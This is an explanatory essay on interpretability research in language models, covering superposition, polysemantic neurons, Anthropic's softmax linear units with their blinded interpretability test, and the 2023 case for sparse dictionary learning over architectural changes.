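# From interpretable-by-design neurons to post hoc dictionary learning in language models

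## Neurons, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, and it aims to describe the computation in parts that a person can understand. Neurons are the obvious parts to start from in a language model, but most have turned out to be hard to understand individually. Researchers can either change a model's architecture or training to make its neurons easier to understand, which is interpretability by design, or leave the model unchanged and search its internal activity for units that are easier to understand, which is post hoc analysis.

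The AI company Anthropic first published a by-design approach. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced one function inside the model and found that people could interpret more of its neurons. Fifteen months later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote that the team had come to regard architectural changes as non-viable. They instead trained a second network to decompose the activity of an ordinary model, an approach that much of the field then adopted.

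### What a neuron computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. This running vector is the residual stream. In each block an attention step moves information between tokens, and then an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward layer) works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP layer computes

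$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $y$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, with its own row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Its activation is large when $x$ lines up with the row, and an active neuron adds a multiple of the column to the residual stream. If the pattern each neuron responds to had one meaning, someone could understand the layer by examining its neurons one at a time.

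Why look at neurons rather than at any other directions in the same space? The reason is the activation function. Take a vector that passes only through linear operations, as the residual stream mostly does. One can multiply it by any invertible matrix $M$, multiply by $M^{-1}$ before the next step, and get exactly the same outputs from a model whose coordinates are now completely different. Nothing in the architecture makes one set of coordinates special. ReLU removes this freedom. Applied to $(3, -1)$ it gives $(3, 0)$, but if one first rotates the vector by 90 degrees to $(1, 3)$, applies ReLU and rotates back, the result is $(3, -1)$. Elhage and colleagues describe a layer like this as having a privileged basis, meaning that its default coordinates are special, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such coordinates. In a transformer the MLP activations have a privileged basis and the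 residual stream, in theory, does not. (Practice is messier. Researchers reported in March 2023, in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series of articles, that individual residual-stream coordinates do carry special significance, and they provisionally blamed the optimizer used in training.)

A privileged basis gives meanings an incentive to line up with neurons. It doesn't guarantee that they will.

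### Features, and neurons that mix them

Individual neurons might correspond to features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three options in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything real that a model may have found but nobody yet understands. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

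They also treated features as directions in activation space. If features $1, 2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Part of the evidence for this comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

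A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Language models seem to have many polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a small model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The neuron may be tracking some deep commonality that people have missed, but with inputs this varied, the simpler explanation is that it responds to several unrelated features.

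Neurons with mixed meanings are especially troublesome because the goal is to understand how neurons act on each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Zoom In*, an early essay on vision models, that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be examined separately. The essay mentioned both remedies in passing: "unfolding" a network into pure features, or training it without polysemanticity from the start.

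### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. The *Toy Models* paper demonstrated it in very small networks. One of them takes five features as input, squeezes them into two numbers and tries to recover the original five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

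The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to it. They then varied sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input.

When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Paired features interfere with each other only when both are present, which is rare at this sparsity. At 90% sparsity the network keeps all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

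An idealised pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Five unit vectors, numbered in order around a circle, are 72 degrees apart, and each feature is read off by its dot product. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the dot products are 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its neighbours (2 and 5), and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU sets all four false readings to zero. It also reduces feature 1 to 0.69, which the network can make up for by using longer vectors. If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, their dot products are only 0.19 each, while that of feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the output contains only feature 2, even though it was absent from the input.

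The drawback of superposition is interference, which occurs only when features are present together. If the five features occur independently, two or more are present on about 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity and on about 8% at 90%. Once features are sparse enough, representing three more of them is worth the occasional error.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can recover fewer features than this suggests. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Under this bound, the maximum number of features is proportional to the number of dimensions and rises as features get rarer. By their formula, the maximum is between six and seven times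 higher when features occur once in 1,000 inputs than when they occur once in 100.

The pentagon network has no activation function in its middle layer, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. To study neurons, the paper used a different task, computing the absolute value of 100 features with 40 ReLU neurons. Giving each feature its own neurons takes two per feature, one for each sign, so there is room for only 20 features. With dense features, every neuron was monosemantic. When each feature was present on 10% of inputs, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were heavily polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations of such a neuron would wrongly conclude that it had a single meaning.

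Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The toy models fit some informal observations. For example, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, as one would expect if that layer distinguishes rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German. But people had already seen this pattern, and nobody knew the true features of a real model to check against.

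### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons. Superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, and there are other causes. In a layer with two neurons and two features, one along $(2, 1)$ and the other along $(1, 2)$, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are no more features than dimensions, and each feature can be recovered exactly. If the neurons' activations are $n_1$ and $n_2$, the first feature has strength $(2n_1 - n_2)/3$. A change of coordinates therefore gives each feature its own coordinate. Under superposition, no change of coordinates can do this, because there are more features than dimensions.

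A network may also do better at its task by letting one neuron stand for several features, even when its architecture rules out superposition. Bricken and colleagues said they had seen this in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, and it became central to their case against trying to make models interpretable by design. In 2022, the working assumption was that removing superposition should produce neurons that each stand for one feature.

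### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues considered superposition solved if researchers had a method for listing all of a model's features. They wanted a complete list for safety reasons, because an argument that a model will never deceive its users would ideally cover every feature it has. They proposed three strategies, and thought all three were feasible if the model didn't need to be competitive but very difficult for modern language models.

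One approach is to build models without superposition, which was easy in the toy networks. Adding a penalty on the sum of the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. If this worked in a real model, the list of features would be the list of neurons, and interference between features would work in the researchers' favour throughout training. The difficulty is performance, because many features of language are extremely rare, and superposition can pack rare features together with the least interference. The paper's example is its own authors, whom language models know about but who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A network with superposition might perform as well as one without it that is several times wider.

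That comparison holds the number of neurons fixed, but the paper argued that the real constraint is compute. In an ordinary MLP layer, more neurons require more compute because the model evaluates every neuron for every token. A mixture of experts instead divides neurons into blocks, and a router activates only a few blocks for each token, so neurons for German text require no computation on French text. With a fraction $1/k$ of its neurons active at a time, such a model can have $k$ times as many neurons for a similar amount of compute.

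Elhage and colleagues took this to an admittedly optimistic limit, in which a model spends computation only on neurons that fire. Suppose that one neuron fires for chess notation on one token in 1,000 and for legal Latin on another one in 1,000. Two dedicated neurons would together fire just as often, so splitting the mixed neuron would remove the interference without adding computation. By this reasoning, mixtures of experts should have less superposition. Real routers switch whole blocks of neurons on and off and achieve only part of the saving in computation, and the supporting calculations were preliminary. They offered the idea as a reason to think that competitive models without superposition remained possible, but did not go as far as recommending mixtures of experts as the way to get them.

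**Find the features afterwards.** The second strategy takes an ordinary model and looks for an overcomplete basis, that is, a set of more directions than there are dimensions, such that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. This is dictionary learning. Its great advantage is that it cannot harm the model's performance, since the model stays as it was. The paper listed four difficulties:

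- Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for.
- The features that come out are "virtual neurons", a step removed from the components that the model actually computes with.
- The engineering is daunting. For a large model one might start from a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and factor it into something a thousand or more times larger.
- Training has already baked in whatever superposition there is, and nothing in the objective works to reduce it.

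A hybrid of the two approaches would change the model enough to reduce superposition, or to make it easier to decode, and then apply dictionary learning to what is left. Elhage and colleagues argued in a footnote that a modest reduction in superposition should barely increase the model's loss. A trained model should already have about the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, and the slope at a minimum is zero. The argument does not cover large reductions.

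They also thought a model without superposition would be useful even if it performed badly. The field had no language model whose true features were known, and researchers could use this one to test methods meant for ordinary models.

### Terms of comparison

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, with the weighted connections between them, that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the full model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measure this in *Sparse Transformer* by switching off every neuron outside the circuit, then dividing the circuit's probability for the correct next token by the full model's. A transcoder, explored by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, is a wide network with few active units that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its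 input. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs a model's activations from those same activations. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a description of a unit, can tell which held-out texts activate it.

### From 2022 to 2026

Anthropic published its softmax linear units in June 2022 and *Toy Models of Superposition* that September. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues turned from changing the architecture to training sparse autoencoders on an unchanged one-layer model. Transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters followed in June 2024. Researchers returned to interpretable-by-design models in 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are zero. In October 2026 Korznikov and colleagues described a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can fire on a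 token. They used it to test how well sparse autoencoders and transcoders recover known neurons.

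## Softmax linear units and the case for designing interpretable neurons

By early 2022 Anthropic's researchers had reverse-engineered small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers, because they could rewrite such a network in an equivalent form without its intermediate activations. The activation function in an MLP layer prevents this, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that they had to find out what the activations meant. They compared a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. They mostly didn't know what the activations in ordinary language models meant, and they had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer.

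### Reverse engineers who choose the hardware

Their proposal started from the fact that researchers who study a language model can also choose its architecture, whereas someone who reverse-engineers a program normally has to take the hardware as given. Many architectures might perform about equally well yet differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. If so, researchers could look for the easier ones and persuade others to use them.

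Elhage and colleagues expected that avoiding superposition during training, if possible, would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. They offered this as an intuition and didn't argue for it at length. They also argued that the search for a better architecture was urgent, because frontier models might soon take months or years to train, and a developer who learned of one after a training run couldn't use it for that model.

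Elhage and colleagues wanted to make neural networks easier to reverse engineer, though they thought that understanding any network would still take a great deal of work. They did not expect to be able to read their models directly, so their aim was more modest than the phrase "interpretable by design" may suggest. Older work under that heading includes rule-based systems that a doctor can read directly, and networks whose output is guaranteed to rise whenever a chosen input rises.

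They also required the new architecture to be competitive. Interpretability is easy to get if performance doesn't matter, since one could replace the whole network with a linear regression, which would be simple to understand but would model language very poorly. By their account, the largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company that adopted an inefficient architecture would have to spend millions more to get equal performance. They thought this would be "a tough sell" even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic, but they left room for designs with a small cost and a large benefit.

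This is an argument about what companies will do, and it applies to models they intend to deploy. An architecture that reduces performance could still be useful for research. But if the goal is to make the most capable models safer, an architecture that nobody uses for those models doesn't help much, so I think it was reasonable to treat performance as a requirement.

### How the activation function works

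Most transformers of the time used the activation function GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each neuron multiplies its input by a gate that depends only on that same input. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which takes the exponential of every coordinate and divides by the total:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

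The gates now add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron's gate can grow only if others shrink. Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition. Elhage and colleagues illustrated it with small vectors:

| Input | After SoLU, rounded |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the first example, the large values almost eliminate the small ones. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6 and the exponential of 1 is about 2.7, so each 4 gets a gate of 0.48 and each 1 gets 0.02.

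The other two examples show why SoLU should encourage features to align with single neurons. A feature that lies along one neuron, as in $(4,0,0,0)$, gets a gate of 0.95 and keeps almost all of its strength. A feature spread over four neurons gets a gate of one quarter on each. The spread feature loses more strength even when the two vectors start at the same length. Both $(2,2,2,2)$ and $(4,0,0,0)$ have length 4, but SoLU reduces $(2,2,2,2)$ to length 1. During training, then, a network can send a stronger signal to later layers by giving a feature its own neuron.

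The exponential also makes small activations very small relative to large ones. If the denominator stays about the same, raising a neuron's input from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by more than five. The layer is therefore approximately sparse, although hardly any activation is exactly zero.

### The cost, and the LayerNorm that removed it

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. To make up for it, a developer would have to train a model roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large, an expense of the kind Elhage and colleagues thought companies would refuse. They noted that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss.

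They then found that adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU restored performance. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, left out here.) They had added it hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training smoother, but later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from LayerNorm letting superposition back in.

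An example with four neurons shows how this can happen. One feature lies along the first neuron, $(4,0,0,0)$, and another is spread over all four, $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The minus signs are needed because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would turn $(1,1,1,1)$ into zeros.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
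| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.6 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| Both: (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | 4.9 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) | 2 |

After SoLU, the single-neuron feature is six times as long as the spread-out one. LayerNorm gives every vector of four coordinates a length of 2 (unless all four are equal), so this difference in length disappears. The spread-out feature comes out exactly as it went in. If both are present, however, the output is almost the same as for the single-neuron feature alone, so the spread-out one is practically lost.

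This matches Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features in their trained models. Under this hypothesis, features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, while features spread across neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. There would therefore still be some benefit to aligning features with neurons, but the network could also keep many features spread out.

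They pointed out something else that follows from the formula. Dividing a whole vector by one number makes no difference to what LayerNorm returns, so the softmax denominator has no effect on the model's behaviour:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) \approx \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

One could train a model with the plain exponential and switch to SoLU afterwards. The competition in the combined layer comes from LayerNorm, which fixes the total length, and the exponential, which gives most of that length to the largest activations. The denominator does change the activations a researcher sees before LayerNorm, which are the ones the team set out to interpret. Later layers receive only the values after LayerNorm.

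### Performance with both changes

With LayerNorm included, SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one SoLU and one ordinary, with the same hyperparameters and otherwise the same architecture. The pairs ranged from 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. The researchers converted differences in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, into a multiplier on model size. For instance, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters would have a multiplier of 2 if it had the loss expected of an ordinary model with 2 billion.

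Every multiplier fell between 0.95 and 1.05, and at 50 billion parameters it was 1.01. The corresponding differences in loss were mostly within 0.01, against total losses of 1.6 to 3. Neither kind of model was consistently better across seven sets of downstream tasks, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and ordinary models at trivia questions. The extra computation slowed training by less than 1%. The team hadn't tuned any hyperparameters for SoLU, so if anything the comparison may have favoured the ordinary models.

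Equal scores don't show that SoLU and GeLU models represent the same information. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for a difference by stitching together SoLU and GeLU models with three and four layers. They took the early layers of one model, fed their output through a trained linear layer into the later layers of another, and measured the loss. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers in a way that ordinary benchmarks don't reveal.

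Their control results allow another explanation. Stitching a SoLU model to itself worked better than stitching a GeLU model to itself, so the later layers of a SoLU model may simply be easier to stitch onto. If so, the asymmetry would be weak evidence about what the early layers represent. The models were also tiny, at 9.4 and 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues doubted whether the result would carry over to much larger ones.

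### The blinded test of 660 neurons

To test whether the neurons were easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues needed a measure they could apply to hundreds of them. Studying a neuron thoroughly is slow; earlier researchers had written two papers about a handful of curve detectors in a vision model. The team settled for checking whether a person could find a plausible interpretation of each neuron at first glance.

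For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which it fired strongly. Red shading showed how strongly it fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the evaluator marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The evaluators were three of the paper's authors, but they saw the neurons in random order and didn't know which model each one came from.

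They judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, which makes 600. The remaining 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU.

| Model | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU, 64 layers | 42% |
| LayerNorm without SoLU, 16 layers | about halfway between ordinary and SoLU |

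For models of up to 40 layers, the effect is hard to attribute to chance. The gap was around 25 percentage points at all four sizes, while the standard error of a difference between two groups of 60 neurons is about 9 points.

The 64-layer result is much less clear. The gap is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The sample is also too small to establish firmly that the benefit of SoLU shrank, though that is the natural reading and the one Elhage and colleagues adopted. They suggested that neurons in the largest model might represent more sophisticated concepts, which one or two minutes of inspection would miss. But if large models were harder to interpret in general, the ordinary 64-layer model would probably have scored lower too, and it scored about as well as the smaller ordinary models. They also suggested that something about deep models or their optimization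 weakens the effect of SoLU. They didn't know which explanation was right, and took the result as a reason to test interpretability ideas on the largest models.

The LayerNorm control's score suggests that LayerNorm alone provides some of the benefit, but with one model and 60 neurons it's impossible to say how much.

Two evaluators rated about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the third gave figures of about 20% and 60%. The third seemed to apply a stricter standard, and in particular was less willing to ignore small activations, so the true effect could be larger than the average suggests. But the third evaluator's larger gap could also arise because the evaluators saw activations after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones and before LayerNorm. A strict evaluator would then find less to object to in a SoLU neuron, even if LayerNorm later enlarged those same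 activations.

In a quick test like this, an evaluator may miss a simple rule or settle on one that is too broad. The evaluators mostly didn't see texts that fit a proposed rule but didn't activate the neuron, so they could have mistaken a neuron that fires on only some mentions of music for a general music neuron.

### What the neurons appeared to do

Elhage and colleagues based their case on both the quick judgments and an informal exploration of the SoLU models, in which they found things they had been unable to find in ordinary models.

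The firmest check was possible in a one-layer model, where, LayerNorm aside, each neuron affects the output only by raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens. One can calculate these effects from the weights. One neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowered those of common English words. Both the examples and the weights supported the interpretation that the neuron responds to base64 text by predicting more of it.

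In larger models, neurons seemed to have different roles at different depths. Many early neurons combined tokens into meaningful units. One fired on "ing" at the end of "Trending", and three others fired on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties, such as a number being used to count people. Some late neurons turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and raised the probability that "rag" would come next, as in "stragglers".

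Elhage and colleagues said they weren't very confident in most of these interpretations, and they didn't systematically compare their models with ordinary ones. Still, the early neurons are significant because their previous efforts had failed most completely in the first MLP layer. Although the method misses many features, it can give researchers a first idea of what to look for.

Researchers elsewhere also tested their methods on SoLU models. *N2G* (2023) describes a program that builds a small graph of the token patterns that activate a neuron, then uses the graph to predict where the neuron will fire on new text. On a six-layer SoLU model, the graphs worked well for the first layer, but precision and recall generally fell in deeper layers. This suggests that simple token patterns describe early neurons much better than later ones. The test included no ordinary model for comparison, so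 it doesn't measure what SoLU contributed.

### The weak activations

Elhage and colleagues looked for direct signs that LayerNorm was restoring spread-out features. They sampled texts across a neuron's whole range of activation, rather than only those that activated it most strongly, and did this both before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, the samples taken after LayerNorm included many more texts that didn't fit the interpretation, especially where the activation was weak.

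One author then looked more closely at a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fit this interpretation. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the interpretation. He sorted the examples informally and without blinding, so bias is possible, but the team found the effect too striking to dismiss.

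A small outside study failed to find the same mechanism. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer SoLU model at a hackathon. They looked for neurons that had low activation before LayerNorm but strongly affected the model's loss when removed, and found no distinct group of them. They also found no sign that LayerNorm amplified tokens more when the MLP layer mattered but no single neuron stood out. They warned that their work was quick and not carefully checked, and they considered the question unresolved. Their results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, but the evidence for it was also thin, consisting of one neuron studied in detail, general impressions of others, and the recovery in performance.

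How much the weak activations matter depends partly on how one defines a monosemantic neuron. Neel Nanda, who worked on the SoLU paper, writes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the standard is fuzzy, and that he would probably apply the term to a neuron that fires very strongly for one feature and slightly for several others. That standard is sensible for identifying a neuron's main role, but inadequate for listing all of a model's features, because the weak activations may contain the rest of them.

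In a note added to the paper later, Elhage and colleagues were more pessimistic about their measure. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that such a neuron would also have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least once researchers optimize for clean strong activations. They concluded that the strongest examples are probably not a good guide for experiments on architecture.

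SoLU enlarges strong activations and shrinks weak ones, which could make a neuron's strongest examples look cleaner while leaving its other meanings in place. A team that compared architectures by these examples would then tend to choose those that move the mixing of meanings into the weak activations. The blinding in the original experiment protected it against wishful evaluators, but not against this problem. By 2023 Bricken and colleagues were examining units across their whole range of activation.

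### A reason to continue and a reason to doubt

Elhage and colleagues thought the particular design mattered less than the general finding that two networks could perform equally well while one had neurons that people found much easier to interpret. If the first serious attempt, with no tuning, could do this without reducing performance, much better architectures might exist. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gave some outside support to the idea that architecture matters. It reported that GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored better for models trained with different activation functions.

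The later caveat weakens this finding but doesn't remove it. Even if the blinded test measured only strong activations, SoLU seems to have aligned more features with neurons, and researchers learned things from those neurons. The test can't show that the network as a whole became easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the remaining features were essential to the model's performance and harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. They also worried that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm would wrongly believe they understood everything. For ruling out dangerous behaviour, a SoLU model could therefore be worse than an ordinary model whose neurons are obviously confusing.

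Comparing the two versions of the model gives reason to doubt the whole approach. Without LayerNorm, SoLU performed much worse. Adding LayerNorm restored performance but apparently also removed much of the pressure against superposition. Elhage and colleagues called this recovery the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis. If they were right, superposition helped the network perform, and any architecture that prevented it would have to make up for the loss in another way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact.

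The recovery also fits other explanations, including the one that led the team to add LayerNorm. Results from a single activation function can't show what is possible for architectures in general. SoLU only shrinks weak activations, so rescaling can restore them. Setting them to exactly zero, as later TopK models do, would prevent this and test much more directly whether neurons come to have one meaning when superposition is no longer available.

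## Anthropic's 2023 case against the architectural approach

Anthropic's researchers trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and found that individual neurons could still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues reported this in October 2023 in *Towards Monosemanticity*, in a short section headed "Why not use architectural approaches?", with a small calculation that explains why it might happen. They concluded that architectural changes could not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

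### From a costly model to an impossible one

In 2022, the main objection to models designed to have interpretable neurons was their cost, and Elhage and colleagues thought even a weak one would be useful for research.

The new objection was that researchers might accept the loss in performance and still not get neurons that each represent one feature. This is much more damaging because, if neurons still mix features in a model where only one neuron is active at a time, the list of neurons isn't a list of features, and the model loses much of its value as a research tool too.

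It is not entirely clear how strongly Bricken and colleagues meant this. Their introduction described sparse architectures as "insufficient to prevent polysemanticity". They called the approach "more fundamentally non-viable" in the section on architecture, but only "less promising" in the contributions statement. Even if an approach is insufficient for full monosemanticity, it could still be worth pursuing to make models easier to understand.

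The team had turned to dictionary learning before it published this argument. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal notes from Anthropic, reported that the team's ad hoc experiments on superposition in real models had been inconclusive and that it was now concentrating on extracting features from trained models. The team hoped either to find superposition in real models or to become much more doubtful about this approach. The note announcing the change gave no argument against architectural approaches, so it's hard to tell how much the one-neuron experiments influenced the decision.

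### Models with one active neuron

If only one neuron in a layer can be active at a time, the layer's activation vector is one-hot, meaning it has a single nonzero entry. The layer then can't use patterns across several neurons to distinguish features, which rules out superposition. The only information it passes to later layers is which neuron fired and how strongly.

Bricken and colleagues tried several times to induce activation sparsity during training, and the most extreme attempt used one-hot activations. Brian Chen, a co-author, ran the experiments. According to the statement of contributions, he produced models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation" and showed that the neurons were still polysemantic. He then constructed the counterexample to explain this result.

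The published account of these experiments is only a few sentences long. It omits the architecture, the number of neurons, the loss, any interpretability ratings and any example of a mixed neuron. No title between October 2023 and March 2024 in Anthropic's index of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* mentions the one-hot models, and a fuller account doesn't seem to have appeared since.

The missing examples matter because a neuron can look polysemantic when it isn't. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a neuron that tracks entropy. It would become more active when a gas is heated and when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic. The one-hot experiments may well have ruled this out, but readers can't check without the examples.

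### Four features and one neuron

The counterexample is a toy model with four features, A, B, C and D. Each input contains exactly one feature, and all four are equally likely. The feature determines the next token, so feature A is always followed by token A, feature B by token B, and so on. The model has a single neuron, so it can assign one set of probabilities to the four tokens when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't.

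Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss on a single token is zero if the model was certain of the correct token, and $\ln n$ if it spread its probability evenly over $n$ tokens that include the correct one.

Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it fires, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token, so the loss is zero. On the other three quarters of inputs, it can do no better than split its probability evenly among three tokens, so the average loss over all inputs is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training would favour the neuron that fires on both, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron.

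It's like trying to identify one of four cards with a single yes-or-no question. "Is it A or B?" is a better question than "Is it A?" because either answer rules out two cards.

Bricken and colleagues thought the same reasoning applied to larger networks. At the limit of activation sparsity, only one neuron is active, so one can ask which inputs that neuron alone should fire on. They concluded that models trained with cross-entropy will generally represent many features in mixed neurons rather than represent fewer cleanly and ignore the rest.

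The result does not depend on making the neuron binary, and the mixed neuron does even better without that restriction. (Calculations from here on are not from the paper unless it is cited.) Let the activation $a$ be 0, 1, 2 or 3 for features A, B, C and D, and number the four tokens in the same way. If token $i$ gets a score of $10ia - 5i^2$, which is linear in $a$ as an MLP layer requires, the correct token is always ahead by at least 5, and the loss is about 0.01. A single neuron can thus separate all four features by how strongly it fires, while being as polysemantic as possible.

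### Adding neurons

The binary example changes when there are more neurons. Suppose there are three, and at most one can fire at a time. The model can use one neuron each for A, B and C, and represent D by having none of them fire. Each neuron then has one meaning, and the loss is zero.

| Binary neurons, at most one active | Equally likely features | Loss with one feature per neuron | Lowest possible loss |
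|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 6.13 | 2.30 |

With two neurons, A and B can each have their own, and C and D are both represented by neither neuron firing. No other arrangement has a lower loss. In general, when features are equally likely, having neurons represent multiple features lowers the loss only if there are at least three more features than neurons.

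The model in the last row has only 99 neurons for 1,000 features. Either one neuron is active or none is, which gives 100 possible states. If the model assigns ten features to each state, it always has ten tokens to choose between, and the loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If it instead gives each neuron a single feature, it predicts perfectly on 99 features but cannot distinguish the other 901. The loss is then $0.901 \times \ln 901 \approx 6.13$, only slightly below the 6.91 of a model with no neurons.

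The counterexample therefore depends on a layer having fewer neurons than features, which seems a safe assumption for an ordinary layer. When Bricken and colleagues later decomposed a 512-neuron layer into as many as 131,072 units, they were still finding more and rarer features, and thought they hadn't found them all.

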